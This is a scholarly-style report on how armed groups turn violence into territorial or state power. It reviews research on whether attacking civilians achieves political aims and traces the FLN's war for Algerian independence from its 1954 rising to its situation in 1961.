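# Armed groups that turned violence into territorial or state power

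## What separates terrorism from guerrilla war and from rebel rule?

Most armed groups that fight a government never come close to replacing it. A few have come to rule a province or a whole country, and some of those deliberately killed civilians along the way. Historians and political scientists have long argued about how much the killing had to do with their rule. The argument is muddled, partly because journalists and officials use "terrorist", "guerrilla" and "insurgent" interchangeably.

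Terrorism here means deliberately indiscriminate violence against civilians. The attackers do not much care which shoppers or passengers they kill, because they aim to influence the wider audience that hears about the attack. Guerrilla warfare consists of hit-and-run attacks by a weaker force on soldiers, police and officials. Insurgency is the whole sustained armed campaign to overthrow a government or take territory from it, by any mix of tactics. Rebel administration consists of the courts, taxes, police and services that an armed group runs where it has influence or control.

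One insurgency can combine terrorism, guerrilla war and rebel rule at the same time. Suppose a group called the League has a few hundred fighters from a poor mountain province who want to bring down the national government. In March, some of its members bomb a market in the capital. In April, others ambush a police patrol on the valley road and disappear before the army arrives. Meanwhile, in the upper villages, which the police stopped visiting a year ago, a League judge settles a quarrel over a field and a League collector takes a share of the harvest. The bombing is terrorism, the ambush is guerrilla warfare, and the work of the judge and the collector is rebel rule. The same man may have taken part in all three.

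Armed groups often combine terrorism with guerrilla war or control of territory. Moghadam, Berger and Beliakova point out in *Say Terrorist, Think Insurgent* that even al-Qaeda and the Islamic State usually fight as guerrillas too, and use political as well as violent means within a larger insurgency or civil war. Merari (1993), in *Terrorism as a Strategy of Insurgency*, gives the older example of Peru's Shining Path, a Maoist movement that occupied towns and controlled large areas of the Ayacucho highlands while bombing and kidnapping in the cities.

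### A disputed word

No definition of terrorism is generally accepted. Merari reports that two Dutch researchers, Alex Schmid and Albert Jongman, examined 109 academic and official definitions. Violence appeared in 83.5 per cent of them, political goals in 65 per cent and fear in 51 per cent. Only 21 per cent mentioned arbitrary or indiscriminate targeting, and 17.5 per cent mentioned civilians or other outsiders as victims.

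The narrow definition above therefore relies on two elements that most definitions leave out. Merari argues that the broader definitions also fit ordinary war, which involves violence, politics and fear too. In August 1945, for example, American aircraft dropped leaflets on Japanese cities to warn the inhabitants of the coming destruction, and both the leaflets and the atomic bombs fit these definitions. A term that covers both Hiroshima and a hijacking does little to explain how small groups gain power. Merari restricts the term to insurgents, excluding states, and gives practicality as his only reason. The same restriction makes sense for a history of armed groups.

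His usage also differs from the narrow one because he counts the assassination of officials as terrorism, which is guerrilla warfare under the definitions used here. The killing of a chosen civilian, such as a villager whom the rebels take for an informer, fits neither term well, because it is not indiscriminate and the victim is not a soldier or official. Merari thinks that rebels who use this kind of intimidation mostly want to force the neutral majority to take a side.

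A paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, instead distinguishes terrorism from insurgency by how often the violence happens. It correctly points out that some terrorist campaigns try to spare civilians and that many armies kill them deliberately, so killing civilians should not be treated as something only terrorists do. But frequency is a poor guide to who gains power. A group that bombs a market every month is using the same tactic as one that does so every year, and neither rate shows who collects taxes in the villages.

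"Terrorist" is also used as an insult. George Bush, as US vice-president, wrote that the philosophical differences between terrorists and freedom fighters were stark. Merari calls this opposition a logical fallacy, because "terrorist" describes a method and "freedom fighter" a cause, so a group can be both, either or neither. He applies the same reasoning to the French Resistance of the Second World War, placing it in a grey zone between guerrilla warfare and terrorism, and expects many readers to take offence. This report likewise uses "terrorism" to name a tactic, whatever the merit of the cause. "Insurgency" is also a neutral term, as the US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012), a handbook for intelligence analysts, states explicitly.

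### Hurting a government and replacing it

An armed group can try to coerce a government by hurting it until it concedes something, or try to displace it by taking over its work in some area.

Coercion leaves the decision with the government. However many bombs go off in the capital, ministers still have to sign the order to withdraw or the law on autonomy. Merari describes the reasoning that might lead them to sign as a rough weighing, more trial and error than calculation, of what the government would lose by yielding against the harm it would suffer by fighting on. Terrorists can increase that harm but can do very little to change what the government would lose by yielding. Their campaign therefore has its best chance where the government can live without the thing in dispute, such as a distant colony, and a very poor chance where yielding would mean the end of the government itself.

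Merari calls this a strategy of attrition, and finds that it is the only theory of terrorism its believers saw as a complete way to win. Their other theories covered how to start a struggle but included no step in which the group itself took power. Nineteenth-century anarchists hoped that a spectacular act, which they called "propaganda by the deed", would draw followers. The Brazilian revolutionary Carlos Marighella counted on provoking a crackdown so harsh that the public would turn against the regime. Some far-right groups in Italy wanted enough disorder to make people ask for a stronger state.

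An armed group can displace a government without anyone's agreement, but doing so takes a great deal of work that explosives cannot do. A bomb in a market may frighten a minister, but it cannot hold a road, collect a tax or judge a dispute. Those jobs take people who will be there the next morning and whom the inhabitants expect to find there next year. The US Government guide distinguishes most insurgents from purely terrorist organisations by the insurgents' objective of controlling a population or a territory.

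Guerrilla warfare can serve either purpose, and it often makes displacement possible. In the League's case, ambushes make the valley road dangerous, so the police patrol less and then withdraw to the district town. Villagers with a stolen cow or a disputed boundary now have no one else to take it to, so the League's judge hears the case. People who use the judge are easier to tax. The tax feeds fighters, who can then start on the next valley. The government doesn't have to agree to any of this, and it may not notice the loss for some time.

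Such control is seldom complete. Merari mentions areas that guerrillas ruled by night and the government by day, and others where the army held the main roads but guerrilla-held territory began a few hundred yards to either side. Still, he regards territory as the most important difference between guerrilla war and terrorism. Land gives guerrillas recruits, supplies and, above all, somewhere to build a regular army. Terrorists spread fear across a country without holding any of it. His comparison is roughly as follows.

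| | Terrorism | Guerrilla warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Size of fighting units | Usually fewer than ten people | Platoons, companies, battalions |
| Targets | State symbols, political opponents, the public at large | Mostly soldiers, police and administrators, also political opponents |
| Intended effect | Psychological coercion | Mainly physical wearing-down of the enemy |
| Control of territory | No | Yes |
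| Uniforms | No | Often |

How rebels govern the territory they hold is now a research subject of its own. Arjona, Kasfir and Mampilly (2015), in *Rebel Governance*, observe that rebels frequently form governments for the civilians in these areas, and that these governments vary a good deal in structure and cause. Nepal's Maoists, for instance, ran mobile courts. Rebels also run courts and collect taxes in some places where the state is still stronger, so the definition of rebel administration includes areas they influence as well as areas they control.

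The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman has written that terrorists generally do not try to seize territory and exercise no direct control over a population. The Real Instituto Elcano's *The interplay between terrorism, insurgency and civil war in the Middle East* quotes this as the conventional wisdom, then questions how well it fits the groups now called terrorist. Hoffman's account describes the tactic accurately, but it does not describe organisations that have grown beyond terrorism and still use it. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, began with bombings, turned to guerrilla tactics as it became able to hold ground in southern Lebanon, and kept planting bombs in places its guerrillas could not reach.

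A group usually stays with terrorism alone because it can do nothing else. According to Merari, all terrorist groups want to become guerrillas, but many are too weak. He notes that West Germany's Red Army Faction always had fewer than thirty active members at one time. He thinks the army would have destroyed Italy's Red Brigades within days if they had tried to hold liberated zones and attack barracks in company strength. Che Guevara did overreach when he took fifteen men to Bolivia in 1966 to start a guerrilla war. He found too little popular support and lost the whole force within a year, although the army he faced was not a good one.

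If he is right, the historical record needs careful reading. Groups that have only terrorism are mostly weak groups, so their failures may owe as much to the weakness as to the tactic. And groups strong enough for guerrilla warfare have, in his view, practically always used terrorism as well, so finding it in the history of a winner does not show that it helped the winner win. (His "practically always" rests on his wide definition, which takes in the killing of suspected collaborators. On the narrow one there would be more exceptions.)

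### How a rebellion can end

Five outcomes are possible for the League. The government can defeat the League by killing, capturing or scattering so many of its members that it can no longer fight. The League can fade away as attacks grow rarer and fighters go home, with no clear end date. The war can continue. The League can negotiate an agreement to lay down its arms in return for an amnesty, some ministries or self-rule for the province. Or it can win outright by taking over the government or the territory it fought for without a power-sharing agreement.

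Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of RAND, an American research organisation, sorted 89 insurgencies in much this way for *How Insurgencies End* (2010). They judged that the government had won 28 and the insurgents 26, while 19 had a mixed result and 16 were still going on or had no clear ending. An insurgent win could include a dramatic political success or a marked gain in minority rights, so the rebels may not have taken power in all 26 cases. The median insurgency lasted ten years.

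Governments and insurgents also tend to lose at different speeds. According to RAND, losing governments often fall quickly, because once collapse seems likely, neutral people and nervous officers change sides, and each defection encourages the next. Beaten insurgents decline more and more slowly, and a war can be over for years before either side knows it. Some defeats are temporary. Peru crushed the Shining Path in 1992, but the group re-emerged ten years later. Military success can also fail to bring political success. The British had suppressed Kenya's Mau Mau rebellion well before 1959, yet by 1963 they had withdrawn and Kenya was independent.

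A group can also succeed on its own terms without advancing on this scale. Merari lists four partial successes that terrorists have achieved more often than full success: recruits, international attention, international legitimacy, and concessions from the opponent. Only concessions are a political result, and even they may fall far short of the group's aim. ETA, the Basque separatist group, wanted independence from Spain, but the Basque provinces got extensive autonomy instead. Merari has no doubt that the violence was a major factor. However, Spain was emerging from dictatorship at the time and also granted autonomy to regions with no comparable armed campaign, so how much ETA's violence contributed is open to question.

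Publicity is even harder to turn into territory or state power. Palestinian attacks in Western Europe peaked in 1973, and in 1974 the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) gained observer status at the United Nations, which did not give it a state. The Arab oil embargo came between the peak of the attacks and the UN decision, and Merari concedes that nobody can isolate what the attacks contributed. Recruitment can benefit another group. In Merari's reading, Russia's Socialist Revolutionaries kept the idea of revolt alive by assassinating ministers, but the better-organised Bolsheviks took power in 1917. A group of thirty people can survive in hiding for decades without gaining either territory or state power.

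### Five groups and five conditions

Each of the armed groups below held territory or took part in forming a new government, and each also killed civilians.

| Group | Dates | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| FLN (National Liberation Front) | Founded in 1954; fought France until 1962 | An independent Algeria |
| Taliban | Emerged in 1994; held Kabul from 1996 to 2001 and took it again in 2021 | Rule over Afghanistan under the movement's strict reading of Islamic law |
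| Islamic State | Grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq; declared a caliphate in 2014 and lost its last territory in Syria in 2019 | A single Islamic state, starting in Iraq and Syria |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) | Formed in 2017; led the offensive that took Damascus in December 2024 | The overthrow of Bashar al-Assad and an Islamic government in Syria |
| JNIM (Group for the Support of Islam and Muslims) | Formed in 2017 by al-Qaeda-linked groups in Mali | Islamic rule in Mali and neighbouring countries, and the departure of foreign forces |

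Hundreds of other groups had violence too. What may set these apart is a supporting condition, meaning something besides violence that helps turn violence into rule. Five candidates recur in the literature on insurgency:

- Popular support is the readiness of civilians to feed, hide, inform and join the fighters, and the US Government guide counts support that comes from fear as well as from sympathy.
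- Territory means territorial control, the ability to keep the opponent out of a place and enforce one's own orders there, or at the least a sanctuary, a place inside or outside the country where fighters can rest, train and store arms with little risk of attack.
- Administration is the daily work of the League's judge and tax collector, on a scale large enough that people come to depend on it.
- Outside sponsors are above all state sponsors, governments that give an armed group money, weapons, training, refuge or troops.
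- A weak opponent is a government whose soldiers desert, whose police prey on the people they should protect, or whose leaders have less at stake in the fight than the rebels do.

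## How often do groups that attack civilians get what they want?

Before 2006, political scientists had hardly ever checked whether terrorist campaigns achieve their aims. Scholars who thought terrorism effective relied mostly on formal models and a few famous cases, such as Hezbollah or the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, avoided favouring the famous cases by starting from all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001.

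Abrahms compared each group's stated aims with what it had achieved. The groups had 42 objectives in total, ranging from a Basque state to a utopian society in Japan, and had been active since 1978 on average. Abrahms judged that they had achieved three of the 42, or 7 per cent. Two were Hezbollah's, which forced the multinational peacekeepers from Lebanon in 1984 and the Israeli army in 2000. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of Sri Lanka's northern and eastern coasts from 1990.

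He scored the groups generously, counting partial successes as successes and crediting terrorism with a result even where a peace process may have brought it about. He treated four "limited successes" as neither successes nor failures, and counting them as successes raises the rate to 17 per cent. For comparison, he cites a study in which economic sanctions, which few people consider a strong weapon, worked 34 per cent of the time.

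### Civilians or soldiers as the main target

Abrahms attributed the failures to the groups' choice of target. He separated groups that attacked civilians more often than military and diplomatic targets from those that did the reverse, which he called guerrilla groups. A count of his case list gives these totals.

| Main target | Groups | Objectives | Achieved | Limited success | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
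| Civilian | 19 | 28 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Military or diplomatic | 9 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

This contrast rests on only two successful groups. If two of the 28 groups had succeeded at random, both would have been guerrilla groups about one time in ten. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tigers in 2009, which leaves Hezbollah as the only remaining success. Both groups also bombed civilians, so the result concerns the share of a group's attacks that were aimed at civilians.

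The groups' aims also mattered. They achieved three of the eight objectives that concerned territory, such as ending an occupation, but none that called for a new political system or the destruction of a country. Abrahms considered target choice the better explanation, because groups that mainly attacked civilians failed even when they wanted only territory. But his list has just three such cases: al-Qaeda's demand that American forces leave the Persian Gulf, and the Basque and Kurdish campaigns for a state. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the target from the effect of the aim.

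Abrahms draws on social psychology to explain this, arguing that people tend to infer what someone wants from the effects of that person's actions. Suppose an armed group bombs a market and demands self-rule for its province. The government sees dead shoppers and concludes that the group really wants to destroy the country. It then sees no point in bargaining, since no concession would satisfy such an enemy. Abrahms found this pattern in how Russia reacted to the apartment bombings of 1999, the United States to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Israel to Palestinian terrorism in the first intifada.

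In a later article, Abrahms added examples from the Islamic State's attacks. The group said it had beheaded the American journalist James Foley to stop US military operations in Iraq, but President Obama then extended the air campaign to Syria. Jordan stepped up its bombing after the group burned a captured Jordanian alive. Abrahms concedes that Spain, which left the coalition in Iraq after the Madrid bombings of 2004, was an exception. All these reactions came soon after the attacks, so they are little evidence of what a government will accept after ten years of war.

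In 2012, Abrahms studied a larger sample of 125 campaigns and again found that governments made fewer concessions to groups that attacked civilians than to those that attacked soldiers. Thomas (2014) points out in *Rewarding Bad Behavior* that this study left out groups fighting protracted civil wars of attrition. It therefore omits many of the groups with a realistic chance of taking over a country.

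Broader counts give a similar rate. *The effectiveness of terrorism* cites three studies, each covering hundreds of groups, in which 7 to 13 per cent achieved some or all of their stated aims. Forty-three per cent ended their campaigns by joining the political process.

### Comparing rebels with other rebels

A success rate of 7 per cent is hard to interpret without a comparison with other rebels, because most armed groups lose whatever their methods. In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared 104 rebel groups that were fighting civil wars in 1989 or later. None of the 24 that used what she calls high-casualty terrorism won outright, while 16 of the other 80 did.

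This result is unlikely to be due to luck. If the 16 victories had been spread randomly among the 104 groups, there would have been about a one in a hundred chance that none of the 24 won.

Fortna's measure is close to the narrow definition of terrorism, and in one respect narrower. According to her data notes, a group qualifies if it systematically bombed unambiguously civilian targets, such as buses, markets and restaurants. Bombing army convoys does not count, nor does shelling towns. She also excludes groups that bombed only targets like power lines and pipelines, where deaths are rare.

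That last exclusion affects seven groups, including South Africa's African National Congress (ANC) and the FMLN, the left-wing guerrillas of El Salvador. Fortna lists the ANC, the FMLN and two others as having reached agreements, and one, Ethiopia's Oromo Liberation Front, as a winner. The Front's victory was modest, since it joined the transitional government in 1991 as a junior partner and left the next year. If all seven counted as terrorist groups, one of 31 terrorist groups would have won outright, against 15 of 73 others. The gap would still be wide, but it would no longer be true that no terrorist group had won outright. Moving the four agreements to the terrorist side would make more difference.

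In Fortna's data, groups that used terrorism were also less likely to reach an agreement. She divides each war into successive stretches, and her model predicts a 1.0 per cent chance of an agreement in a single stretch for groups that used terrorism and 6.6 per cent for those that did not. Over ten stretches, leaving aside every other way a war can end, the chance would be about 10 per cent for groups that used terrorism and about 50 per cent for the others.

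The wars fought by the terrorist groups also lasted longer. This is some evidence against the idea that terrorism is simply a mistake, since a tactic with no benefits should lead to a group's defeat sooner. Fortna argues that terrorism helps a group survive but makes it harder for the group to win.

The League's case shows how terrorism can help a group survive while making it less likely to win. A handful of people can keep a bombing campaign going after the army has retaken every village in the province, and the army may never find them. If soldiers respond by rounding up young men at random, some of those men's brothers will join. The League can last for decades this way. But the bombing doesn't win any territory. It frightens off townspeople who might have preferred the League to a corrupt governor, and it makes it harder for any minister to be seen talking to the League's leaders. A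 group in this position may be unable to win if it continues terrorism, even though stopping could expose it to defeat now.

Attacking civilians also makes it harder for a group to win foreign support. Jessica Stanton, whose coding Fortna used, argues in *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes* (2020) that rebels who spare civilians can appeal to Western governments and international organisations for diplomatic support. The appeal works best where the government is committing abuses and the rebels are not.

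Leaders may not have chosen to attack civilians. Abrahms and his co-author Phil Potter think that junior members often drive these attacks, because they have fewer resources, less experience and a reputation to build. Abrahms and Potter found that groups attacked civilians more after drone strikes had killed their leaders. If they are right, terrorism can continue for years without any leader having decided that it works.

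### Studies that found terrorism pays

Studies disagree about whether terrorism lowers the odds of successful bargaining. Abrahms described the research as "rather united" on the view that it does, in an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, but two studies of African civil wars reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

Thomas tracked 106 rebel groups, 45 of which had used terrorism, month by month from 1989 to 2010, recording whether the government held formal talks with each group and what it conceded. Groups that carried out more attacks in one month were more likely to get talks in the next. With other factors at their averages, the chance of talks was about 30 per cent after a month without attacks and about 88 per cent after a month with roughly twenty. Groups that had carried out ten attacks also won major concessions at nearly twice the rate of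 groups that had carried out none. For political concessions alone, which exclude such things as food and medicine, the rate was about one and a half times as high.

She explains this through what the economist Thomas Schelling called the power to hurt. Attacks on civilians show that the government cannot protect people, who then look to the rebels for safety. If the army retaliates indiscriminately, even more people turn to the rebels. This weakens the government's position and makes it more willing to negotiate.

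Groups averaged 0.36 attacks a month and very few came near ten or twenty, so the most striking figures rest on a small number of cases. Attacks were measured a month before talks, so they came first, but the prospect of talks could still have caused them if groups stepped up their violence to improve their bargaining position.

The other study, Wood and Kathman's *Too Much of a Bad Thing?* (2013), used monthly data for the same continent and years. It found that a negotiated settlement became more likely as rebels killed more civilians, up to a point, and less likely after that. In Good Authority's *Debating the benefits of rebel brutality*, Wood and Kathman put the turning point at about 400 deaths a month. Wood's *Doing Well by Doing Bad* says instead that killing may become counterproductive as it approaches thousands of deaths a month. Most rebel groups never come close to either figure.

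Wood and Kathman see preliminary evidence that settlements become rarer beyond the turning point because more rebels win. If so, this is the most direct challenge to Fortna's result. But a force that can kill 400 people a month is usually already large and able to move around the country, and that strength could explain both the killing and the victory.

### Different violence, different success

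The four main studies measured different things.

| Study | Violence counted | Success counted |
|---|---|---|
| Abrahms (2006) | Attacks by groups on the US list, sorted by main target | Achieving the group's stated aims |
| Fortna | Systematic, deadly bombing of plainly civilian targets | A peace agreement or outright victory |
| Thomas | Attacks on non-military targets, including assassinations and kidnappings | Formal talks, or concessions on the rebels' demands |
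| Wood and Kathman | All deliberate killing of civilians by rebels | A negotiated settlement |

The number of African groups counted as using terrorism depends heavily on the definition. Thomas counts 45 such groups. Fortna, whose wars cover many of the same years, classes no group in Sub-Saharan Africa as using high-casualty terrorism. The difference could come entirely from their definitions. Fortna's measure leaves out massacres with rifles or machetes, which have killed far more African villagers than market bombs have. Thomas includes killings of local officials, which count as guerrilla warfare under the narrow definition.

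Thomas's theory also depends mostly on selective violence. In it, rebels win people over by punishing those who help the government and sparing those who don't, and she accepts that indiscriminate attacks can backfire. Her findings therefore contradict Fortna's less than their titles suggest, since a group may well force a government to talk by killing its mayors and informers but gain nothing by bombing a bus station.

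Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Thomas argues that getting into negotiations is itself a gain, because rebels seldom win concessions without them and governments hate to grant them. About a third of the groups she studied had explicitly asked for talks. But a government can negotiate for years without conceding anything important. Thomas gives the example of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in north-eastern Nigeria. By 2013 it dominated much of Borno State, and the government had offered to negotiate several times. Nigeria has never ceded Borno to it. This case would count as evidence that terrorism works if success means an offer of talks, but as evidence against it if success means ruling territory.

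Fortna's outcomes are more useful for studying groups that want territory or a state, though her "agreement" category includes a wide range of results. For example, she counts the Provisional IRA's war with Britain as ending in an agreement because of the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which left Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom.

RAND's comparison of 89 insurgencies, which used yet another set of cases, also links broad terror campaigns with defeat.

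### Missing wars and weak groups

None of these four studies covers the wars against European colonial rule, because Abrahms's groups were all still active in 2001 and the other three studies start in 1989. They therefore leave out the FLN and the Irgun, a Jewish underground group that fought the British in Palestine. Thomas still cites the Irgun as a case where terrorism helped bring about a withdrawal.

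The gap matters because, on Merari's reasoning, terrorism has its best chance in a war over a distant colony. Most governments in Fortna's data were fighting for survival or for part of their own country. Her result is good evidence about such wars, but it cannot settle whether terrorism helped to end colonial rule.

The weakness that Merari saw in most terrorist groups could also explain the whole pattern. In *Forum 27 (2021) on Max Abrahms. Rules for Rebels*, Wirtz, Crenshaw and Cronin (2021) review the book in which Abrahms argues that smart leaders avoid terrorism and stupid ones fall into it. Martha Crenshaw objects that precise attacks on guarded targets take resources that small groups lack. A group may bomb soft targets because it is weak, then choose targets more carefully as it grows.

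Fortna partly addresses this problem. She includes only groups strong enough to fight a civil war, which excludes very small underground groups, and she accounts for each group's strength relative to the government. Crenshaw notes that Fortna does not find that weakness matters. However, the data rate relative strength on a five-point scale, from much weaker than the government to much stronger, and groups with the same rating can differ enormously. Fortna's estimate is more convincing than a simple count of failures, but less convincing than an experiment would be.

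Another difficulty is that many attacks have no known perpetrator, and leaders who want public support have good reason to deny killing civilians. Some groups may look restrained only because they did not admit their attacks, which would make restraint seem more successful than it was. *Terrorism in armed conflict* (Fortna, Lotito and Rubin, 2022) addresses this problem with a dataset of 409 rebel organisations from 1970 to 2013. Where the culprit is uncertain, the dataset lists possible groups with a measure of the uncertainty. It covers nearly four times as many groups as Fortna's comparison and measures deliberately indiscriminate terrorism separately, so researchers can rerun that comparison without relying on bombs as the test.

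### What happened after the data ended

Some of Fortna's wars were still going on when she coded them. Their endings offer a test that nobody could have designed in advance.

The Taliban appear twice in her data. She codes them as not using terrorism when they took power in 1996, and as using it, and still fighting, after 2003. Their victory in 2021 makes one outright win among the 24 that used terrorism, or about 4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the rest. A gap that large could arise by chance about one time in eighteen, compared with one in a hundred before the 2021 victory was counted. "Terrorists never win" is no longer true of her sample, and the evidence that they seldom win is weaker than it was. It is unclear how much the bombings contributed to the victory, since the Afghan army was collapsing. The change in the Taliban's coding also fits Crenshaw's objection, because the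 movement began bombing civilians after it had lost power and was weak.

The outcomes for groups that Fortna codes as non-terrorist also need updating. One of them, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement, ended its war with an agreement that allowed a referendum, and in 2011 South Sudan became an independent state with the movement in charge.

Three more of the terrorist groups in her study that were still fighting have since stopped or begun to stop. The FARC, Colombia's largest guerrilla army, signed a peace agreement in 2016 after more than fifty years of war. The agreement guaranteed it ten seats in Congress for two terms, but splinter groups went on fighting. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines, did much better. It signed an agreement in 2014, and in 2019 its leaders took charge of the interim government of a new autonomous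 region. The PKK, a Kurdish movement that had fought Turkey since 1984 without winning a Kurdish state, announced in May 2025 that it would dissolve, and some of its fighters burned their weapons two months later.

By Fortna's coding, the FARC and the MILF would both now count as successes, so her finding about agreements has weakened, as has her finding about victory. This is unsurprising if terrorism makes wars longer, because the groups that use it will tend to be still fighting when a study ends, and any agreements they reach later won't be counted. A low chance of success in any given year can still add up to a fair chance over fifty years, though the FARC got only ten seats in Congress after fighting that long.

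Some groups on Abrahms's list have also changed since he compiled it. ETA disbanded in 2018 without a Basque state. Hamas, one of the groups that mainly attacked civilians, won a Palestinian election in 2006 and took over the Gaza Strip in 2007 by defeating the security forces of its rival Fatah in a week of street fighting. It was still ruling Gaza when its attack on Israel in October 2023 set off a devastating war. A study of concessions or peace agreements would miss the takeover, because no government agreed to it.

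## How did the FLN win Algeria after losing on the battlefield?

The statistical studies exclude wars against European colonial rule, so they omit the FLN's victory in Algeria, the best-known victory of a movement that bombed civilians. The FLN began fighting France in November 1954, and Algeria became independent in July 1962. By then the French army had beaten the FLN almost everywhere inside the country. *A Diplomatic Revolution* (Connelly, 2002) reports that fewer than 15,000 FLN fighters remained in Algeria when formal peace talks opened in May 1961. They moved in groups of ten or twenty, had nothing heavier than mortars and machine guns, and faced half a million French troops.

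France invaded Algeria in 1830 and had treated it as part of France since 1848. In 1954 about 8.4 million Muslims lived there alongside fewer than a million European settlers, who held most of the best land and dominated the Algerian assembly. In May 1945 about a hundred settlers died in an anti-French riot in Sétif. In reprisal, French forces and settlers killed fewer than 4,000 Muslims by the official count, 15,000 to 20,000 according to European historians, and 45,000 according to Algerian sources. By 1954 many young nationalists saw no point in legal politics, and the main nationalist party, led by the veteran Messali Hadj, had split. Nine former members of its secret armed wing decided that a rising would force the other nationalists to unite.

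### A small rising and a large reaction

On the night of 31 October 1954, small groups of FLN members began attacking police posts and army installations across Algeria. According to a RAND case study of the war, there were 300 attackers, armed with hunting rifles, shotguns and home-made bombs. The United States Army Special Operations Command's *Case Studies in Insurgency and Revolutionary Warfare*, first published in 1963, puts the number of militants at 2,000 to 3,000. Most Muslims ignored the call to arms, and French officials thought the attacks were another tribal revolt that would be over in a few months.

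The French response helped the FLN. Police arrested every nationalist they knew of, regardless of party, so men who had nothing to do with the uprising went to prison for it. The army disarmed the rural clans, including friendly ones, which left France's supporters in the villages with no protection against the rebels.

On 20 August 1955, around the port of Philippeville, about 200 FLN soldiers led villagers with axes, knives and clubs against barracks, European civilians and Muslims who worked with the French. They killed 123 people, 52 of them Muslims. Until then the FLN had aimed only at military and government targets, according to Country Studies' *Philippeville*, and the regional commander decided to escalate. Soldiers, police and settlers then killed Muslims in far greater numbers, though no reliable count exists. The government admitted to 1,273 dead and called them all guerrillas.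 The FLN claimed 12,000, a figure that RAND repeats as fact. An aide to the French governor-general privately told an American diplomat that the army had killed more than 20,000 within a month.

Historians also disagree about the original attack. Marynower (2011), reviewing a book by the historian Claire Mauss-Copeaux, reports that 34 civilians died in the village of El Alia and seven at Aïn Abid. Marynower accepts Mauss-Copeaux's finding that the widely repeated stories of castrated men and disembowelled women were false. A reviewer for the Académie des sciences d'outre-mer prefers a rival account and accuses Mauss-Copeaux of gross errors.

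The political effect is clearer. Muslims fled to the mountains, and many joined the rebels there. By the end of 1955 the FLN had about 6,000 regular soldiers and perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 part-time fighters. That September, 61 Muslim deputies in the Algerian assembly, whom France had counted on to support its reforms, declared that most of the population now favoured an Algerian nation. Two of the FLN commanders who planned the attack later said they had wanted to relieve their hard-pressed comrades elsewhere and make the uncommitted take sides. They succeeded mainly because the French killed at least ten people for every one who had died in the attack.

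### Becoming the only party to talk to

The FLN had meanwhile set out to become the *interlocuteur valable*, the only body with which France could negotiate. It accepted other nationalists as individuals but refused to form a coalition with their parties. In 1956 it was joined on these terms by the leaders of the association of Muslim religious scholars and by Ferhat Abbas, a moderate who had once sought equality within France. The association and Abbas's party dissolved themselves, leaving no allied party that could later make a separate peace.

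Messali Hadj refused to join the FLN and founded a rival movement, the MNA. The FLN killed MNA members. In May 1957 FLN fighters murdered about 300 men near the village of Melouza, where the MNA had support. The feud between the two groups also killed some 4,000 people in France, many of them in cafés. Shooting a known MNA member was selective violence, but the killing at Melouza was much closer to terrorism.

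This brutal campaign helped the FLN keep the MNA out of talks with France in 1961. In March, a week before the talks were due to begin, the French minister in charge said he would consult the MNA as well, and the FLN called them off. The talks opened in May without the MNA because by then it had too few followers in Algeria to deliver a ceasefire.

### Defeat in the city, at the border and in the mountains

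The FLN's campaign in Algiers grew out of a series of reprisals. In June 1956 France guillotined two FLN prisoners, and the FLN promised to kill a hundred Frenchmen for every fighter executed. In August settlers blew up a house in the Casbah, the old Muslim quarter, killing dozens. On 30 September FLN members planted bombs in two cafés popular with young settlers and in the Air France terminal. The US Army estimates that the bomb network had only 50 to 150 committed members.

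In January 1957 the French government gave a parachute division full powers in Algiers. The paratroopers sealed off neighbourhoods, arrested about 24,000 people and tortured suspects systematically. Some 3,000 prisoners disappeared. By the autumn the FLN's network in the city was gone. The FLN's executive committee, which had been running the war from Algiers, had already fled, and its surviving members soon settled abroad.

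The FLN still had sanctuary in Morocco and Tunisia, which had become independent in March 1956, partly because France hoped that concessions there would isolate Algeria. Both countries let the FLN train soldiers and store arms. In 1957 the French army therefore built the Morice Line along the Tunisian border, an electric fence with minefields, searchlights and radar-directed artillery, and stationed 40,000 troops behind it. It built a similar barrier along the Moroccan border. RAND reports that the defenders killed 85 per cent of those who tried to cross the Morice Line, and that the FLN suffered 3,000 casualties in repeated attempts between March and May 1958. Around 20,000 FLN soldiers stayed in Tunisia until the end of the war.

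The fence kept weapons from reaching the units inside Algeria. French staff officers privately admitted that the FLN had plenty of volunteers but could not arm them. General Maurice Challe, who took command in December 1958, then attacked those units in large offensives that moved from west to east across the country through 1959. Earlier commanders had spread their men thinly among garrisons, but Challe concentrated his reserves on one mountain range at a time. Light "hunting commandos", some of them carried by helicopter, followed the rebel bands day and night. The army also moved between one and two million villagers into guarded camps, where the fighters could no longer get food from them.

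Connelly's figures, from French intelligence reports, show that the number of FLN fighters inside Algeria peaked in 1958 and was falling steadily by the end of 1959. In June 1960 Si Salah, the FLN's commander in the region around Algiers, despaired of help from the leaders abroad and went secretly to Paris to discuss a ceasefire with President Charles de Gaulle. More Algerians carried arms for France, including over 150,000 Muslim auxiliaries by RAND's count, than for the FLN inside the country.

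War on the Rocks warns that French officers wrote about their "pacification" of Algeria partly to persuade sceptical politicians that it worked, which is a good reason to doubt their claim to have won over the villages. The collapse of the guerrilla units is harder to doubt, because the FLN admitted it too.

Estimates of the war's dead differ widely. RAND gives 17,500 French soldiers and between 200,000 and one million Muslims. Connelly gives a total of up to 500,000. The Algerian state has long put the number of martyrs at 1.5 million.

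### Taxes without territory

By 1961 the FLN controlled hardly any Algerian territory, but it still collected taxes. French administration had never properly reached the countryside, where four-fifths of the population lived, and by 1956 FLN committees there were raising money and doing some of the work of local government. In Algiers, each of the FLN's three districts was supposed to have a finance commission of five established businessmen. They worked out how much other businessmen should pay, kept the books and hid the revenue in their own firms' accounts. A separate squad dealt with people who disobeyed, using methods that ranged from threats to murder.

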